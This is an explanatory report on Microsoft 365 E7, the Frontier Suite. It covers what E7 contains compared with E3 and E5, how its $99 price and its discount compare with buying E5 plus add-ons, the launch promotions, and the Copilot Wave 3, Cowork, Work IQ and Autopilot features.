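# Microsoft 365 E7, the Frontier Suite: contents, price and reception

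## What Microsoft announced in March 2026

Microsoft 365 E7, which Microsoft also markets as the Frontier Suite, is a software licence for large organisations. Each licence gives one employee the Office applications, company mail and file storage, security products, an AI assistant, and coverage under a product for managing AI agents (software that uses an AI model, with access to data and tools, to carry out steps towards a goal). It went on sale on 1 May 2026 at a list price of $99 per user per month, above E3 and E5, the two tiers Microsoft had previously offered to large organisations.

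Microsoft announced E7 on 9 March 2026. Judson Althoff, who runs the company's commercial business, wrote the main post, *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust*. He announced that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant, was getting a new set of features called Wave 3 and would run on newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Agent 365, the product for managing agents, would go on general sale on 1 May at $15 per user per month, the same day as E7.

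Wave 3 also brought Copilot Cowork, which Microsoft built with Anthropic to carry out long, multi-step tasks. It was much less finished than the rest of Wave 3. In a separate post, *Copilot Cowork*, Microsoft described a research preview with a limited set of customers and promised wider early access in late March.

On 2 March, a week before the announcement, Mary Jo Foley, editor in chief of the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft, reported in *Microsoft 365 E7* (Foley, 2026) that a "long-rumored" tier was close, that it would include Copilot and Agent 365, and that it might add identity features from outside E5. Foley also relayed a price of $99 from Business Insider's sources. A Microsoft spokesperson replied on 3 March that the company had nothing to share, but Althoff confirmed all of these details on 9 March.

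Microsoft announced a flat price per user on 9 March, although Foley's sources had expected a hybrid price, partly per user and partly by consumption. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had encouraged that expectation on 4 March, when he told a Morgan Stanley conference that the industry would probably end up with subscriptions with usage limits, plus a meter. Foley (2026) noted in *M365 E7 to Launch May 1 for $99 Per User Per Month* on 9 March that Microsoft did not explain how, or whether, E7 would license the agents themselves.

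E7 and Agent 365 went on sale on schedule, as Microsoft confirmed on its blog on 1 May (carolinestanford, 2026, *Microsoft 365 E7 and Agent 365 are now generally available*).

### The tiers below E7

Microsoft sells these suites through per-user licences, or seats. An organisation assigns each seat to one employee's account and pays the monthly price regardless of how much that employee uses the software. At list price, 1,000 seats of E7 cost $99,000 a month. Employees of one company can hold different tiers, so a buyer has to decide how many employees, if any, need E7.

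E3 is the basic enterprise tier. It covers what most people mean by Office (Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook), along with mail, shared files and a first layer of security. E5 adds telephone and conferencing features, the data analysis tool Power BI Pro, and much fuller versions of four families of security and management products whose names recur in everything Microsoft writes about E7:

- Defender detects and responds to attacks on devices, mail and accounts.
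- Intune manages laptops and phones.
- Purview finds and protects sensitive data and keeps the records that lawyers and auditors ask for.
- Entra handles sign-in and access.

The comparison below follows Microsoft's *Subscription License Suites*, the company's official licensing table, as it stood in November 2026.

| | E3 | E5 | E7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office applications, mail, file storage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
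| Teams Phone, audio conferencing, Power BI Pro | No | Yes | Yes |
| Defender | Endpoint Plan 1, Office 365 Plan 1 | Endpoint Plan 2, Office 365 Plans 1 and 2, Identity, Cloud Apps, IoT | As E5 |
| Intune | Plans 1 and 2, Remote Help, Advanced Analytics | As E3, plus Endpoint Privilege Management, Enterprise Application Management, Cloud PKI | As E5 |
| Purview | Data Loss Prevention | As E3, plus Information Protection and Governance, Insider Risk Management, eDiscovery and Audit | As E5 |
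| Security Copilot | No | Yes | Yes |
| Entra | Entra ID Plan 1 | Entra ID Plan 2 | Entra ID Plan 2 and the Entra Suite |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | No | No | Yes |
| Agent 365 | No | No | Yes |

According to Foley, E5 had been the top tier of this range since 2015. Over the following decade, and especially in the later years, Microsoft sold new security, governance and collaboration features to E5 customers as separately priced extras. In 2022, when Microsoft last gave a figure, 12 per cent of its Office 365 and Microsoft 365 subscribers were on E5. Microsoft may have seen more to gain from moving the rest up to E5 than from building a higher tier.

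Copilot went on sale in late 2023, according to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the new E7 Microsoft 365 tier*, and its list price for enterprises was $30 per user per month on top of the user's existing plan. In May 2026 Microsoft was still telling customers that Copilot was an add-on that required an eligible base plan, such as Business Premium (a plan for smaller companies), E3 or E5. A company that wanted its staff to have the most complete set of features therefore bought both E5 and Copilot for each person.

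That rule has since changed. According to Topedia Blog's *Licensing updates for Microsoft Cloud products* (2026), published on 2 December, Microsoft now sells Copilot as a standalone licence that requires no base plan, and it no longer takes new orders for the old add-on. Customers who already have the add-on can renew it or change the number of seats.

### The four parts of E7

Microsoft 365 E5 makes up most of E7 and provides the applications, mail, storage, security and compliance tools in the table's middle column. Microsoft 365 Copilot is the paid AI assistant that works inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams. Agent 365 lets an IT department register, monitor, restrict and secure the AI agents in its organisation. The Entra Suite controls who or what can access the organisation's applications and networks.

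Agent 365 is a product for AI agents, but it is priced per user. Microsoft told its resellers on 1 May that each licence covers a person who manages or sponsors agents, or who uses agents to do work on their behalf. Support for agents that operate with their own credentials and permissions, which Microsoft calls "AI teammates", was still in preview at that point.

In the same message to resellers, Microsoft named Work IQ alongside the four parts. Work IQ is the layer that supplies Copilot and agents with context from a company's mail, files, meetings and working relationships. But it has no separate row in the licensing table, where Microsoft defines E7 in a footnote as E5, Copilot, the Entra Suite and Agent 365.

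The announcement also left some doubt about which security features E7 adds to E5. Althoff wrote that E7 includes the Entra Suite "and advanced Defender, Intune and Purview security capabilities", which readers could easily take to mean features beyond those in E5. Microsoft's *Powering Frontier Transformation with Copilot and agents* (2026), published the same day, lists the advanced capabilities, including Entra's, as part of the E5 component. The licensing table supports this second reading. Every Defender, Intune and Purview entry under E7 also appears under E5, and only the Copilot, Agent 365 and Entra Suite rows are unique to E7.

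Some of the E5 entries were new, which may explain part of the confusion. In December 2025, three months before it first mentioned E7 publicly, Microsoft (2025) announced that it would add three Intune products to E5 during 2026. These were Endpoint Privilege Management (which controls who gets administrator rights on a device), Enterprise Application Management, and Cloud PKI (which issues digital certificates). Customers had previously bought them as add-ons or in a separate Intune Suite. Microsoft was also rolling out Security Copilot, an AI tool for security teams, to all E5 customers, with 30 days' notice before activation. An E5 customer reading Althoff's post in March might not have had all of these yet, but did not need E7 to get them.

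E7 extends Defender and Purview in one respect, by applying them to agents as well as people through Agent 365. *Secure agentic AI for your Frontier Transformation* (2026), from Microsoft's security division, lists the functions this involves, from data-loss rules on the prompts agents receive to the detection of attacks on agents. It marks several Defender functions and Purview's risk signals as still in public preview on 1 May.

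Microsoft offers E7 with or without Teams, its meeting and chat application. Buyers of the version without Teams need a separate Teams subscription to use the telephone and conferencing features. By November 2026, the licensing table also listed counterparts for education (A7) and government (G7).

### The Frontier Suite and the Frontier program

Microsoft uses the name "Frontier" for two different things. The Frontier Suite is E7, a paid licence. The Frontier program gives organisations early access to unfinished features, and they join it by changing a setting.

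The Frontier program and the Frontier Suite overlapped from the start. Agent 365 was in preview through the program before it became part of the suite. On 9 March the program was also the only way to use Anthropic's Claude models in Copilot's main chat, and Cowork was due to arrive through it later that month. Anyone with a Copilot licence could have these features if an administrator had switched the program on, though a reader of the announcement could reasonably have concluded that they required E7.

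Buying E7 does not enrol anyone in the program. Microsoft's June 2026 guidance for administrators lists three settings: no access (the default), all users, or specific users. At that time the program was open only to organisations with Copilot licences, which E7 includes. The features remain previews, and Microsoft warns that they may change.

In November 2026 Microsoft dropped the condition. The setting now appears for every organisation, and neither the organisation nor the user needs a Copilot licence, according to Topedia Blog's *Frontier access now includes Microsoft Teams, Outlook, OneDrive and SharePoint* (2026). Users still need a licence for any product they want to try. The program also expanded to include preview features in Teams, Outlook, OneDrive and SharePoint, whether or not they involve AI.

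Microsoft made the change mostly for administrative reasons. It had long run a separate early-access setting, Targeted release, for products such as Teams and SharePoint. Asböck (2026) reported in October, in *Microsoft 365 Targeted release will be retired*, that Microsoft will retire that setting in January 2027. The Frontier program takes over its role.

Topedia Blog's *New unified release preferences in the Microsoft 365 admin center* (2026) describes how administrators can now find all the release choices in one place. An organisation picks either Standard release, which delivers finished features as Microsoft rolls them out, or Deferred release, which delivers major ones about 30 days later. It can add Frontier to either. Microsoft does not move people from Targeted release into the new scheme, so someone has to enrol them by hand. Employees who run the Beta Channel, a test version of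 the desktop applications, get Frontier features in those applications regardless of the Frontier setting.

The Frontier program still matters to E7 customers because much of what Microsoft announces is not yet generally available. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 new features at Ignite, the company's November 2026 conference, and 76 of them were generally available. The headline Copilot features (Autopilot, Copilot Workspaces and Copilot Code) needed the Frontier program, an extra licence, or both.

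### Microsoft's reason for a new tier

Althoff's explanation was that customers had told Microsoft "E5 alone is no longer enough" and wanted one product instead of several tools they would have to combine themselves. He cited no survey or count of customers for this.

The post's longer argument is about intelligence and trust. By intelligence, Althoff meant context. A model can draft a document from nothing, but it lacks information about how a particular company works, who works with whom, or which file is current. Microsoft offers Copilot with Work IQ to supply that context. Trust meant control over agents, which companies were creating faster than their IT departments could track. Althoff gave Microsoft as an example, saying that with Agent 365 it could see more than 500,000 agents inside the company. He also cited a forecast by the research firm IDC of 1.3 billion agents by 2028, from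 a paper that Microsoft sponsored. By this argument, E5 falls short because it includes neither the assistant nor the tools to manage agents.

Foley had suggested a more commercial motive the week before: only about three per cent of Microsoft's 450 million business subscribers had bought Copilot, and a bundle might persuade more of them to buy it. Both explanations could be true, since E7 at the right price would suit both customers who want a single product and a company that wants to sell more Copilot seats. Althoff's last argument for E7 was that, at $99, it costs less than its parts bought separately.

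## What $99 buys and how it compares with E5

Althoff's claim that E7 costs less than its parts is correct at list price. How much that matters to a buyer depends on which of the parts an employee would otherwise have had, and on which month's prices go into the sum. These are Microsoft's US list prices per user per month:

| | Until 30 June 2026 | From 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 E3 | $36 | $39 |
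| Microsoft 365 E5 | $57 | $60 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | $30 | $30 |
| Entra Suite | $12 | $12 |
| Agent 365 (on sale from 1 May) | $15 | $15 |
| Microsoft 365 E7 (on sale from 1 May) | $99 | $99 |

The E3 and E5 figures come from a price list Microsoft (2026) published in February. On 3 December Microsoft was still selling E7 at $99 to customers who committed to a year. That price covers only the seat, and some Copilot and agent work costs extra.

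When Microsoft announced E7 in March, E5 cost $57 per employee per month, so E7 cost $42 more, an increase of 74 per cent. Office Watch put the increase at 65 per cent because it used E5's July price of $60, which is the right comparison for anyone buying now. The difference is then $39 a month, or $468 a year, per employee.

The price increase from E3 is much larger. E7 cost 175 per cent more than E3 at March prices and costs 154 per cent more at current prices. Moving an employee from E3 to E5 adds $21 a month, and moving from E5 to E7 adds nearly twice as much.

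Microsoft has used price gaps between tiers to steer customers before. According to *Understanding Microsoft 365 E7 Licensing* (2026) by SAMexpert, an advisory firm that does not sell Microsoft licences, E5 stayed at $57 after March 2022 while E3 rose to $36, and the narrower gap made E5 look like better value. The firm thinks Microsoft designed E7 to make a separate $30 Copilot licence look like a poor deal in the same way.

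### The July 2026 increase

Microsoft announced the July increase in December 2025, in the same post as the new E5 features. E3 and E5 both went up by $3, or 8 per cent for E3 and 5 per cent for E5. Copilot was exempt, and Microsoft (2026) confirmed in a March Q&A that E7 was too, although E7 customers would also get the new features. *Microsoft 365 packaging and pricing changes for July 2026* (2026), by the Microsoft licensing training firm Licensing School, confirms that the changes took effect.

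Existing customers keep their old price until their first renewal after the 1 July increase, and Microsoft let customers whose renewal fell before July lock in the old price for another term. So in December 2026, one company may be paying $57 for E5 while another pays $60. Both get the new E5 features, because Microsoft gives them to every eligible customer regardless of price.

The $3 increase in E5's price also made E7 look like a better deal, though E7 itself didn't change. The extra cost of E7 over E5 fell from $42 to $39, and the saving over buying the parts separately grew by $3.

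### How big the discount is

At current list prices, E5, Copilot, the Entra Suite and Agent 365 cost $117 bought separately. E7 costs $99, so the saving is $18, or about 15 per cent. In May and June, when E5 still cost $57, the parts came to $114 and the saving was $15, or 13 per cent.

This explains most of the disagreement between published figures. Office Watch reported that the research firm Gartner had calculated a discount of 13.2 per cent, which matches $15 off $114. Gartner compared it with discounts of 14.5 per cent for E3 and 16.4 per cent for E5 against their own components, and argued that a bigger bundle should have a bigger discount. The comparison is harder now because the July increase changed the prices of E3, E5 and several of their components. Neowin's *Microsoft debuts $99/month E7 tier for Microsoft 365 enterprise* put the saving at about 17 per cent of the $117 total,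 which is too high.

The percentage discount is larger when E5 is left out of the calculation. A customer who already has E5 pays $39 for three products that list at $57, a saving of $18, or 32 per cent. But *Microsoft 365 E7 Suite Available* (Miller, 2026) gives a saving of $15, or 28 per cent, for the same three products. Miller, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, uses the prices for adding them to E5 after 1 July, so the old E5 price cannot be the reason for the lower figure.

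The most likely reason is the price of the Entra Suite. If a $15 saving is 28 per cent, the three products cost about $54 together, $3 less than list. Licensing School's *Microsoft Entra Suite* explains that the $12 price is for users with Entra ID Plan 1, the version in E3, and that users with Plan 2, the version in E5, have a separate add-on. Microsoft advertises "special pricing" on the suite for E5 customers and tells them to ask their sales representative for the price. If that price were $9, both of Miller's figures would be correct. The $9 is an inference from the arithmetic, not a price Microsoft publishes.

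SAMexpert objects that Microsoft's material for resellers reaches its $117 total by using the $12 price for Entra Suite, although a customer with E5 would qualify for the lower price. On that view, the real saving is unknown. If Entra Suite cost $9, the saving would be $15, or 13 per cent of the $114 total for the separate parts.

A more basic problem with the $18 is that a company saves it only if it would otherwise have bought everything in E7. Microsoft first announced a general sale price for Agent 365 on the same day as E7, so in March no customer had an existing Agent 365 bill for E7 to reduce. The Entra Suite had been available since July 2024, but Miller reports that Directions on Microsoft had not seen much customer interest in it.

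### What one user costs on E5 with add-ons

The table compares the monthly list price of E7 with that of E5 plus whichever add-ons an employee needs. The $57 E5 column applies to companies that have not yet renewed at the new price.

| Needed besides E5 | Cost with E5 at $60 | Cost with E5 at $57 | E7 at $99, against the $60 column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $60 | $57 | $39 more |
| Entra Suite | $72 | $69 | $27 more |
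| Agent 365 | $75 | $72 | $24 more |
| Entra Suite and Agent 365 | $87 | $84 | $12 more |
| Copilot | $90 | $87 | $9 more |
| Copilot and Entra Suite | $102 | $99 | $3 less |
| Copilot and Agent 365 | $105 | $102 | $6 less |
| All three | $117 | $114 | $18 less |

At current list prices, E7 is cheaper than E5 plus separate add-ons only for a user who needs Copilot and at least one of the other two products, the Entra Suite and Agent 365. E7 costs $39 more than E5, and Copilot accounts for $30 of that. The Entra Suite and Agent 365 each cost more than the remaining $9, so needing either one along with Copilot makes E7 cheaper. Without Copilot, the other two together cost $27, which is less than the $39 difference.

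For an employee who already has E5 and Copilot, moving to E7 costs $9 more a month. SAMexpert describes this as paying $9 for $27 worth of products, which is accurate at list price. For 1,000 employees, the increase comes to $108,000 a year.

The case for E7 is weakest for a company that needs only the Entra Suite on top of E5 and Copilot. E7 saves that company $3, and the saving disappears if the company still pays $57 for E5 or can buy the Entra Suite for $9. With both of those prices, E5, Copilot and the Entra Suite would cost $96, which is $3 less than E7.

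An employee may not need the whole Entra Suite either. SAMexpert lists its parts separately, with Entra ID Governance at $7, Internet Access at $5 and Private Access at $5. At those prices, E5, Copilot and Entra ID Governance would cost $97, which is $2 less than E7. The case for E7 is slightly stronger for someone who needs Agent 365, since E7 is $6 cheaper than E5 with Copilot and Agent 365, and still $3 cheaper for a company on the old E5 price.

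For the many employees who do not need E5, the comparison should start from E3. E3 with Copilot costs $69. Adding the Entra Suite, at the $12 price that does apply to E3, brings the total to $81, which is $18 less than E7. However, according to SAMexpert, in June 2026 Microsoft sold Agent 365 only to users who had E5, Business Premium or a particular security package for frontline staff. A large company would normally have to upgrade an E3 user who needs Agent 365 to E5 first, and the table above would then apply.

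### Versions with and without Teams

The $99 price includes Teams. Office Watch gives $90.45 for E7 without it, and Microsoft has listed E5 without Teams at $51.45 since July, up from $48.45. Leaving out Teams takes $8.55 off either suite, so the difference between them stays at $39, but the percentages change. E7 without Teams costs 76 per cent more than E5 without Teams, and the $18 saving is 17 per cent of what the parts cost separately without Teams.

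E7 costs $9 more than E5 with Copilot when both include Teams. Prices with and without Teams are easy to mix up in a quote, and comparing E7 without Teams ($90.45) to E5 with Copilot and Teams ($90) makes the difference look like only 45 cents.

Microsoft began separating Teams from its suites in response to pressure from the European Union. In its agreement with the European Commission, Microsoft promised that any percentage discount it offers customers in the European Economic Area on a suite with Teams will also apply to the version without Teams. Customers there on multi-year contracts can switch to the version without Teams when they place their annual order and keep their percentage discount.

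Microsoft publishes separate E7 prices for the currencies of the European Economic Area, according to SAMexpert, so European buyers cannot rely on converting $99 at the day's exchange rate. *Microsoft 365 E7 Promotions*, by the reseller Schneider IT Management, reports that Microsoft cut its euro prices for cloud products by 7.4 per cent in February 2026 because the dollar had weakened.

### The launch promotions

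Few large customers pay list price for everything, and Microsoft was discounting E7 from the first day. Licensing School reported in its launch notice that three promotions of between 10 and 20 per cent were planned for May. The three that resellers went on to publish were slightly less generous:

| Discount | Minimum seats | Commitment | Price per user per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | One year | $89.10 |
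| 15% | 100 | One year | $84.15 |
| 15% | 300 | Three years | $84.15 |

Customers could get these discounts only through the Cloud Solution Provider programme, in which Microsoft's partners sell its licences. Organisations that bought E7 under an Enterprise Agreement, Microsoft's multi-year contract for large customers, had to negotiate their own price. SAMexpert gives an upper limit of 9,999 seats for each offer. According to schneider.im, the discounts applied to new purchases, renewals and mid-term upgrades, and customers could add seats later in the year at the same reduced price. An earlier discount on E5 made no difference.

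Before the launch, SAMexpert had predicted that Microsoft would need to charge about $85 to win many customers, and it pointed out that the 15 per cent discount brought E7 almost exactly to that price. At $84.15, E7 also cost less than E5 and Copilot together at their list prices, so the rule about needing two products no longer applied, even for a user who did not use the Entra Suite or Agent 365.

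But E5 and Copilot were on promotion as well. The *Microsoft Licensing Newsletter* (2026) from Ultima, an IT services company, listed 15 per cent off E5 on annual terms until 30 June, and Microsoft was offering some customers 15 per cent or more off Copilot. A company that qualified for 15 per cent off both in June would have paid $73.95 for the pair, about $10 less than the discounted E7. Comparing E7's promotional price with list prices for everything else makes the bundle look like a better deal than it was.

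Schneider.im and SAMexpert both gave 31 December 2026 as the end date for the E7 promotions, but Microsoft seems to have stopped them three months early. TrustedTech's *The Ultimate List of Microsoft 365 Promotions and Discounts* (2026), a reseller's list updated on 27 October, records that the promotions on E5, E7 and the enterprise version of Copilot all ended on 30 September. In July, Cloud Factory's *FY27 kicks in* (2026) had already advised Microsoft's partners to plan their sales around a "September 30 wall". Anyone who finds the December date in an older article should check it with a reseller.

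Because the promotion ends early, a customer who took the one-year offer at $84.15 in August 2026 will have to pay the full $99 to renew in August 2027, an increase of almost 18 per cent, unless Microsoft has a new promotion by then. The three-year offer postpones the same increase until 2029.

### What Microsoft was offering at the end of 2026

On 1 October Microsoft introduced a "growth margin", which pays partners for winning new customers, selling more seats and getting people to use the products. According to TrustedTech, Microsoft says this doesn't change customers' prices. Partners could pass some of the money on to customers, but customers have no published discount to cite.

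TrustedTech lists one remaining offer tied to E7, which provides free capacity for Copilot Studio (Microsoft's tool for building agents) rather than a lower seat price. A customer who buys at least 300 new annual E7 seats through CSP, switches on usage-based billing and buys at least five annual capacity packs gets up to five more free for 12 months. The offer runs until 31 December 2026. SAMexpert gives the price of a pack as $200 a month. If the customer would have used the extra capacity, five free packs are worth $1,000 a month, about 3 per cent of the $29,700 monthly price of 300 seats.

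Microsoft is discounting E3 much more heavily. Between 27 October 2026 and 30 June 2027, eligible new customers who buy 300 or more E3 seats for a year can get 30 per cent off. The discount applies to the price the partner pays. If the partner passes it on in full, E3 costs $27.30, and E7 at list price costs more than three and a half times as much. The conditions exclude most existing Microsoft 365 customers. Two smaller E3 discounts, 20 per cent for selected customers on one-year terms and 10 per cent on three-year terms, run until the end of December.

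### Copilot on its own

Most comparisons between E5 and E7 depend on the price of Copilot, which Microsoft has often discounted. SAMexpert describes a series of promotions during 2025 and 2026, including standing offers of 15 and 20 per cent and one of 30 per cent for customers with 300 or more seats. Microsoft also raised the limit on eligible CSP promotions from 2,400 licences to 9,999, a change SAMexpert dates to February 2026. Foley also reported that some large customers were negotiating their own discounts.

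Small reductions are enough to change the answer. With everything else at list price:

- For a user who needs Copilot and the Entra Suite, E7 stops being cheaper once Copilot costs less than $27, a discount of 10 per cent.
- For a user who needs Copilot and Agent 365, the threshold is $24, or 20 per cent.
- For a user who needs all three, Copilot would have to fall below $12, or 60 per cent off, which is beyond any promotion that SAMexpert records.

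A company that got 30 per cent off Copilot before the end of September therefore has little financial reason to move to E7 before the discount expires, except for employees who need all three products.

The published enterprise discounts on Copilot have ended, but smaller organisations and charities can still get discounts. Copilot Business, for companies with up to 300 users, costs $18 with a 15 per cent discount that Microsoft has extended to 31 December 2026. According to TrustedTech, validated nonprofits can get 15 to 40 per cent off Copilot on top of their usual 15 per cent discount.

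Small companies can also get most of what E7 contains for much less. Since July, Microsoft (2026) has sold Business Premium with Copilot as a permanent package at $32. Business Premium is one of the plans that qualify a user for Agent 365, and it includes the Entra ID Plan 1 that the Entra Suite requires. Adding Agent 365 and the Entra Suite at list price brings the total to $59, which is $1 less than E5 alone. The package lacks E5's fuller security and compliance tools, and a company can buy it for no more than 300 users, which rules it out for the large organisations Microsoft aims E7 at.

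The most recent change is the standalone Copilot licence, which Microsoft announced in October and was selling by 2 December in enterprise and Business versions. Topedia Blog reports that Microsoft has renamed the older licences "Microsoft 365 Copilot (add-on)" and "Microsoft 365 Copilot Business (add-on)", so a company may now see two products with nearly the same name on its invoice.

This does not change the table for an employee who already has E5, provided the new licence costs the same $30 as the old add-on, which a buyer should confirm in the quote. The change matters more for employees with no Microsoft 365 plan, such as those at a company that uses another supplier's mail and office software. Until this autumn, giving one of them Copilot meant buying a Microsoft plan as well, and E3 with Copilot cost $69 at list price. The company can now buy Copilot alone and decide about a suite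 later.

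## Copilot Wave 3, Copilot Cowork and the OpenAI and Anthropic models

Copilot accounts for most of the price difference between E5 and E7. Wave 3 comes with the Copilot licence, so an employee with E3 and Copilot gets the same Copilot features as one with E7.

Before March 2026, people mostly used Copilot to find answers and draft text. With Wave 3, Microsoft wanted Copilot to edit files directly and, through Cowork, carry out jobs that run for minutes or hours.

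### Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and chat

In Word, Copilot can now rework an existing document into a polished draft. In Excel it puts real formulas into the spreadsheet. In PowerPoint it builds slides with the company's own layouts and brand kit, and in Outlook it drafts and refines emails. The user can see and reverse each change. Microsoft called these features "Agent Mode" in preview and dropped the name in March, although some of its administrator documentation still used it afterwards.

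Copilot saves its work to OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage services, so it doesn't leave copies on people's laptops. It follows the permissions and sensitivity labels already on a file. A sensitivity label marks a document as, for example, confidential and limits what people can do with it. If the label forbids extracting the content, Copilot does not process the file.

On 9 March, the editing features were generally available in Word and Excel, and were due to reach PowerPoint and Outlook over the following months.

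Users can now also ask Copilot in chat to create a document, spreadsheet or presentation, schedule a meeting, or write and send an email. Scheduling was available at launch, and Microsoft promised broad availability of email sending that spring. Users can also work with outside applications such as Adobe, Monday.com and Figma directly in the chat window. Employees can build simple agents with Agent Builder.

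In November, at its Ignite conference, Microsoft added full Office editing to the Copilot application. Colleagues can now work on the same file there, and it makes little difference whether they start in chat or in Word.

### Work IQ and the claim that it makes Copilot more accurate

A model needs access to a company's data to answer questions such as what a customer agreed to last week. It usually gets this access through a connector, which lets it search an outside system such as a mailbox and read what it finds. Work IQ is Microsoft's attempt to improve on connectors. *Work IQ Models Work for Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Helm, 2026) describes it as a service that analyses an organisation's Microsoft 365 data for patterns of work and relationships. Copilot can then use the company's own terms in its answers and follow the company's security rules. Other applications and agents can use Work IQ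 through programming interfaces, though most uses need a Copilot licence.

Suppose a manager asks for a project's current budget, and six spreadsheets match the search. A connector can return all six, but Work IQ should also help Copilot identify the one the project team is using and ignore the rest. Microsoft argued at Ignite that access to information is not enough and that the hard part is identifying what matters for the task. It said its customers add 10 billion files and 90 billion emails to Microsoft 365 every week.

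Althoff made a stronger claim in March, writing that Work IQ is why Copilot is "faster, more accurate and more trusted" than products that combine models and connectors alone. Microsoft gave no test or data for this in the announcement, though the claim is plausible, since a model should make fewer mistakes when it starts from the right spreadsheet.

Since then, Microsoft has offered evidence mostly about cost. *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026) reported that Copilot Cowork was 30 to 40 per cent cheaper per prompt than Anthropic's Claude Cowork with a Microsoft 365 connector. Microsoft staff ran the comparison in June, with 125 test runs across 12 prompts. Both products used Claude Opus 4.8, which is the right design for separating the effect of context from the effect of the model. Microsoft did not publish scores for the answers, which would have made this close to a test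 of Althoff's claim. The cost comparison also has a weakness, because Microsoft calculated its own costs from internal logs and Anthropic's from public developer prices.

At Ignite, Microsoft cited a report by the research firm GigaOm, which found that "for comparable quality" Copilot was 84 per cent cheaper than Claude for an everyday user and 68 per cent cheaper for an advanced one. The report can't support a claim about accuracy, because it compares the products at equal quality. Microsoft also publishes demonstrations in which Copilot and its rivals from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answer the same prompts, but these are marketing material and Microsoft chose what to show.

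The nearest thing to an independent test comes from the consultancy SEI (2026). One of its consultants put 115 questions about a single large Excel file to 12 combinations of product, model and settings, and scored the answers by hand. Claude Opus did as well inside Copilot as it did directly from Anthropic when both ran at high effort, a setting that makes the model spend longer on a problem. That result is reassuring for a company that wants to use Claude through Copilot. Raising the effort from low to high improved scores by 7 to 10 points. The test provides little evidence about Work IQ, though, because everything the models needed was in one file.

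No independent test of Althoff's accuracy claim appears to exist. A company with a few Copilot licences could run a small one. It would take questions about its own projects that staff can already answer and put them to the same Claude model through both Copilot and Anthropic's connector. The people marking the answers should not know which product each answer came from.

### A Cowork task from request to result

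When Microsoft announced Cowork, it described four example tasks. One of them, preparing for a customer meeting, shows the process well because it involves several applications.

The user describes the outcome they want, such as a briefing, a presentation and a follow-up email for next week's meeting. Cowork turns the request into a plan and asks questions if something is unclear. It then collects relevant material from the user's email, past meetings and files, using context from Work IQ.

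Next, Cowork produces a briefing in Word, supporting analysis and a presentation for the client, and sets aside preparation time in the user's calendar. It works in the background. The user can check progress, change the instructions or pause the job, and can run several other tasks at the same time.

Cowork shows the user its recommended actions and waits for approval before applying them. In Microsoft's calendar example, Cowork reads the schedule, asks what the user wants to prioritise, and points out conflicts and low-value meetings. It declines or moves those meetings only after the user agrees.

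At the end, the user has a set of files in Microsoft 365 that colleagues can open and edit, and a draft email to the customer summarising key decisions, with the latest files attached.

The approval step helps prevent unwanted actions, such as declining a meeting with an important client. It does much less to catch a wrong figure in a presentation, which the user will only find by reading the slides. This checking reduces the time Cowork saves, and Microsoft's examples don't account for it.

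Cowork works within the company's existing identity, permissions and compliance rules, and administrators can audit what it did. When Microsoft released Cowork in June, it lacked data loss prevention, a common safeguard that stops sensitive information from going where it shouldn't. Microsoft listed the feature as "coming soon".

### How it differs from Anthropic's Claude Cowork

Copilot Cowork uses the technology behind Claude Cowork, so the two products plan and carry out tasks similarly. They differ more in where they run those tasks.

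Copilot Cowork runs in an isolated environment in Microsoft's cloud. It does not store files on the user's computer, and a task continues when their laptop is off. At its launch in January 2026, Anthropic's Claude Cowork was a feature of the Claude desktop application and worked on local folders the user gave it access to.

They also reach company data by different routes. Copilot Cowork works across Outlook, Teams, Word, Excel, SharePoint and OneDrive, and has Work IQ built in. Claude Cowork can reach Microsoft 365 through a connector, which is how Microsoft set it up for the cost comparison. For data outside Microsoft 365, Copilot Cowork relies on plugins. Nine from outside companies were ready at the June release, including ones from the legal AI company Harvey, the financial data provider LSEG and the whiteboard company Miro. Copilot Cowork could also browse the web through Edge on the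 user's computer, but only for customers in the Frontier program.

The difference in location has since narrowed. At Ignite, Microsoft said that Copilot on Windows can use information on the local PC and carry out actions there. Copilot Cowork still suits a company best if most of its work is already in Microsoft 365. The connection to Work IQ is worth less to an employee whose work is in local folders or in systems for which Microsoft has no plugin.

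### From research preview to Home and Autopilot

Customers in the Frontier program could use Cowork from 30 March, after the limited research preview. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier* explained that an administrator also had to allow agents and Anthropic's models. Organisations in the EU had to switch on those models themselves.

Cowork became generally available on 16 June, after less than three months in the program. Microsoft said that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, were using it. By November the figure was nearly 80 per cent. A company can be counted even if only a few of its employees use Cowork, so these figures are a poor guide to how widely employees use it. A better indication of use inside one firm comes from the drug company Eli Lilly, where more than 5,000 people use Cowork each month.

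With the June release, Microsoft also began charging for each Cowork task, on top of the Copilot licence that Cowork requires. The feature was off by default, so a company could not run up charges until an administrator enabled it.

At Ignite in November, Microsoft made Home, the Copilot application's new opening screen, generally available. Home combines Chat and Cowork, and the user types every request into the same box. If a request looks complex, Copilot may recommend moving it to Cowork, and does so if the user agrees. This is convenient for employees, but by accepting the suggestion they can move from work covered by the licence to work their employer pays for separately.

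Microsoft also began releasing Autopilot to Frontier customers at Ignite. Unlike Cowork, which starts when someone gives it a task, Autopilot can act without a prompt. It can watch a Teams channel, follow up on emails or manage a recurring process such as a supplier review. Colleagues can mention it by name in a chat. Each Autopilot has its own identity in the company's systems and a named manager, and the user decides what work it takes on.

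Copilot Code, the other large addition, builds small applications and dashboards from a plain-language description. Microsoft said at Ignite that general release was a few weeks away.

An E7 licence includes the full Copilot licence, but that does not make everything in the Copilot application free to use:

| Feature | Status in early December 2026 | Does the E7 price cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams | Generally available | Yes |
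| Chat, Home and Office editing in the Copilot application | Generally available | Yes |
| Researcher, Analyst and Agent Builder | Generally available | Yes |
| Work IQ as part of Copilot | Generally available | Yes |
| Copilot Cowork | Generally available | Access only; usage costs extra |
| Copilot Code | General release expected within weeks | Access only; usage costs extra |
| Autopilot | Preview in the Frontier program | Access only; usage costs extra |

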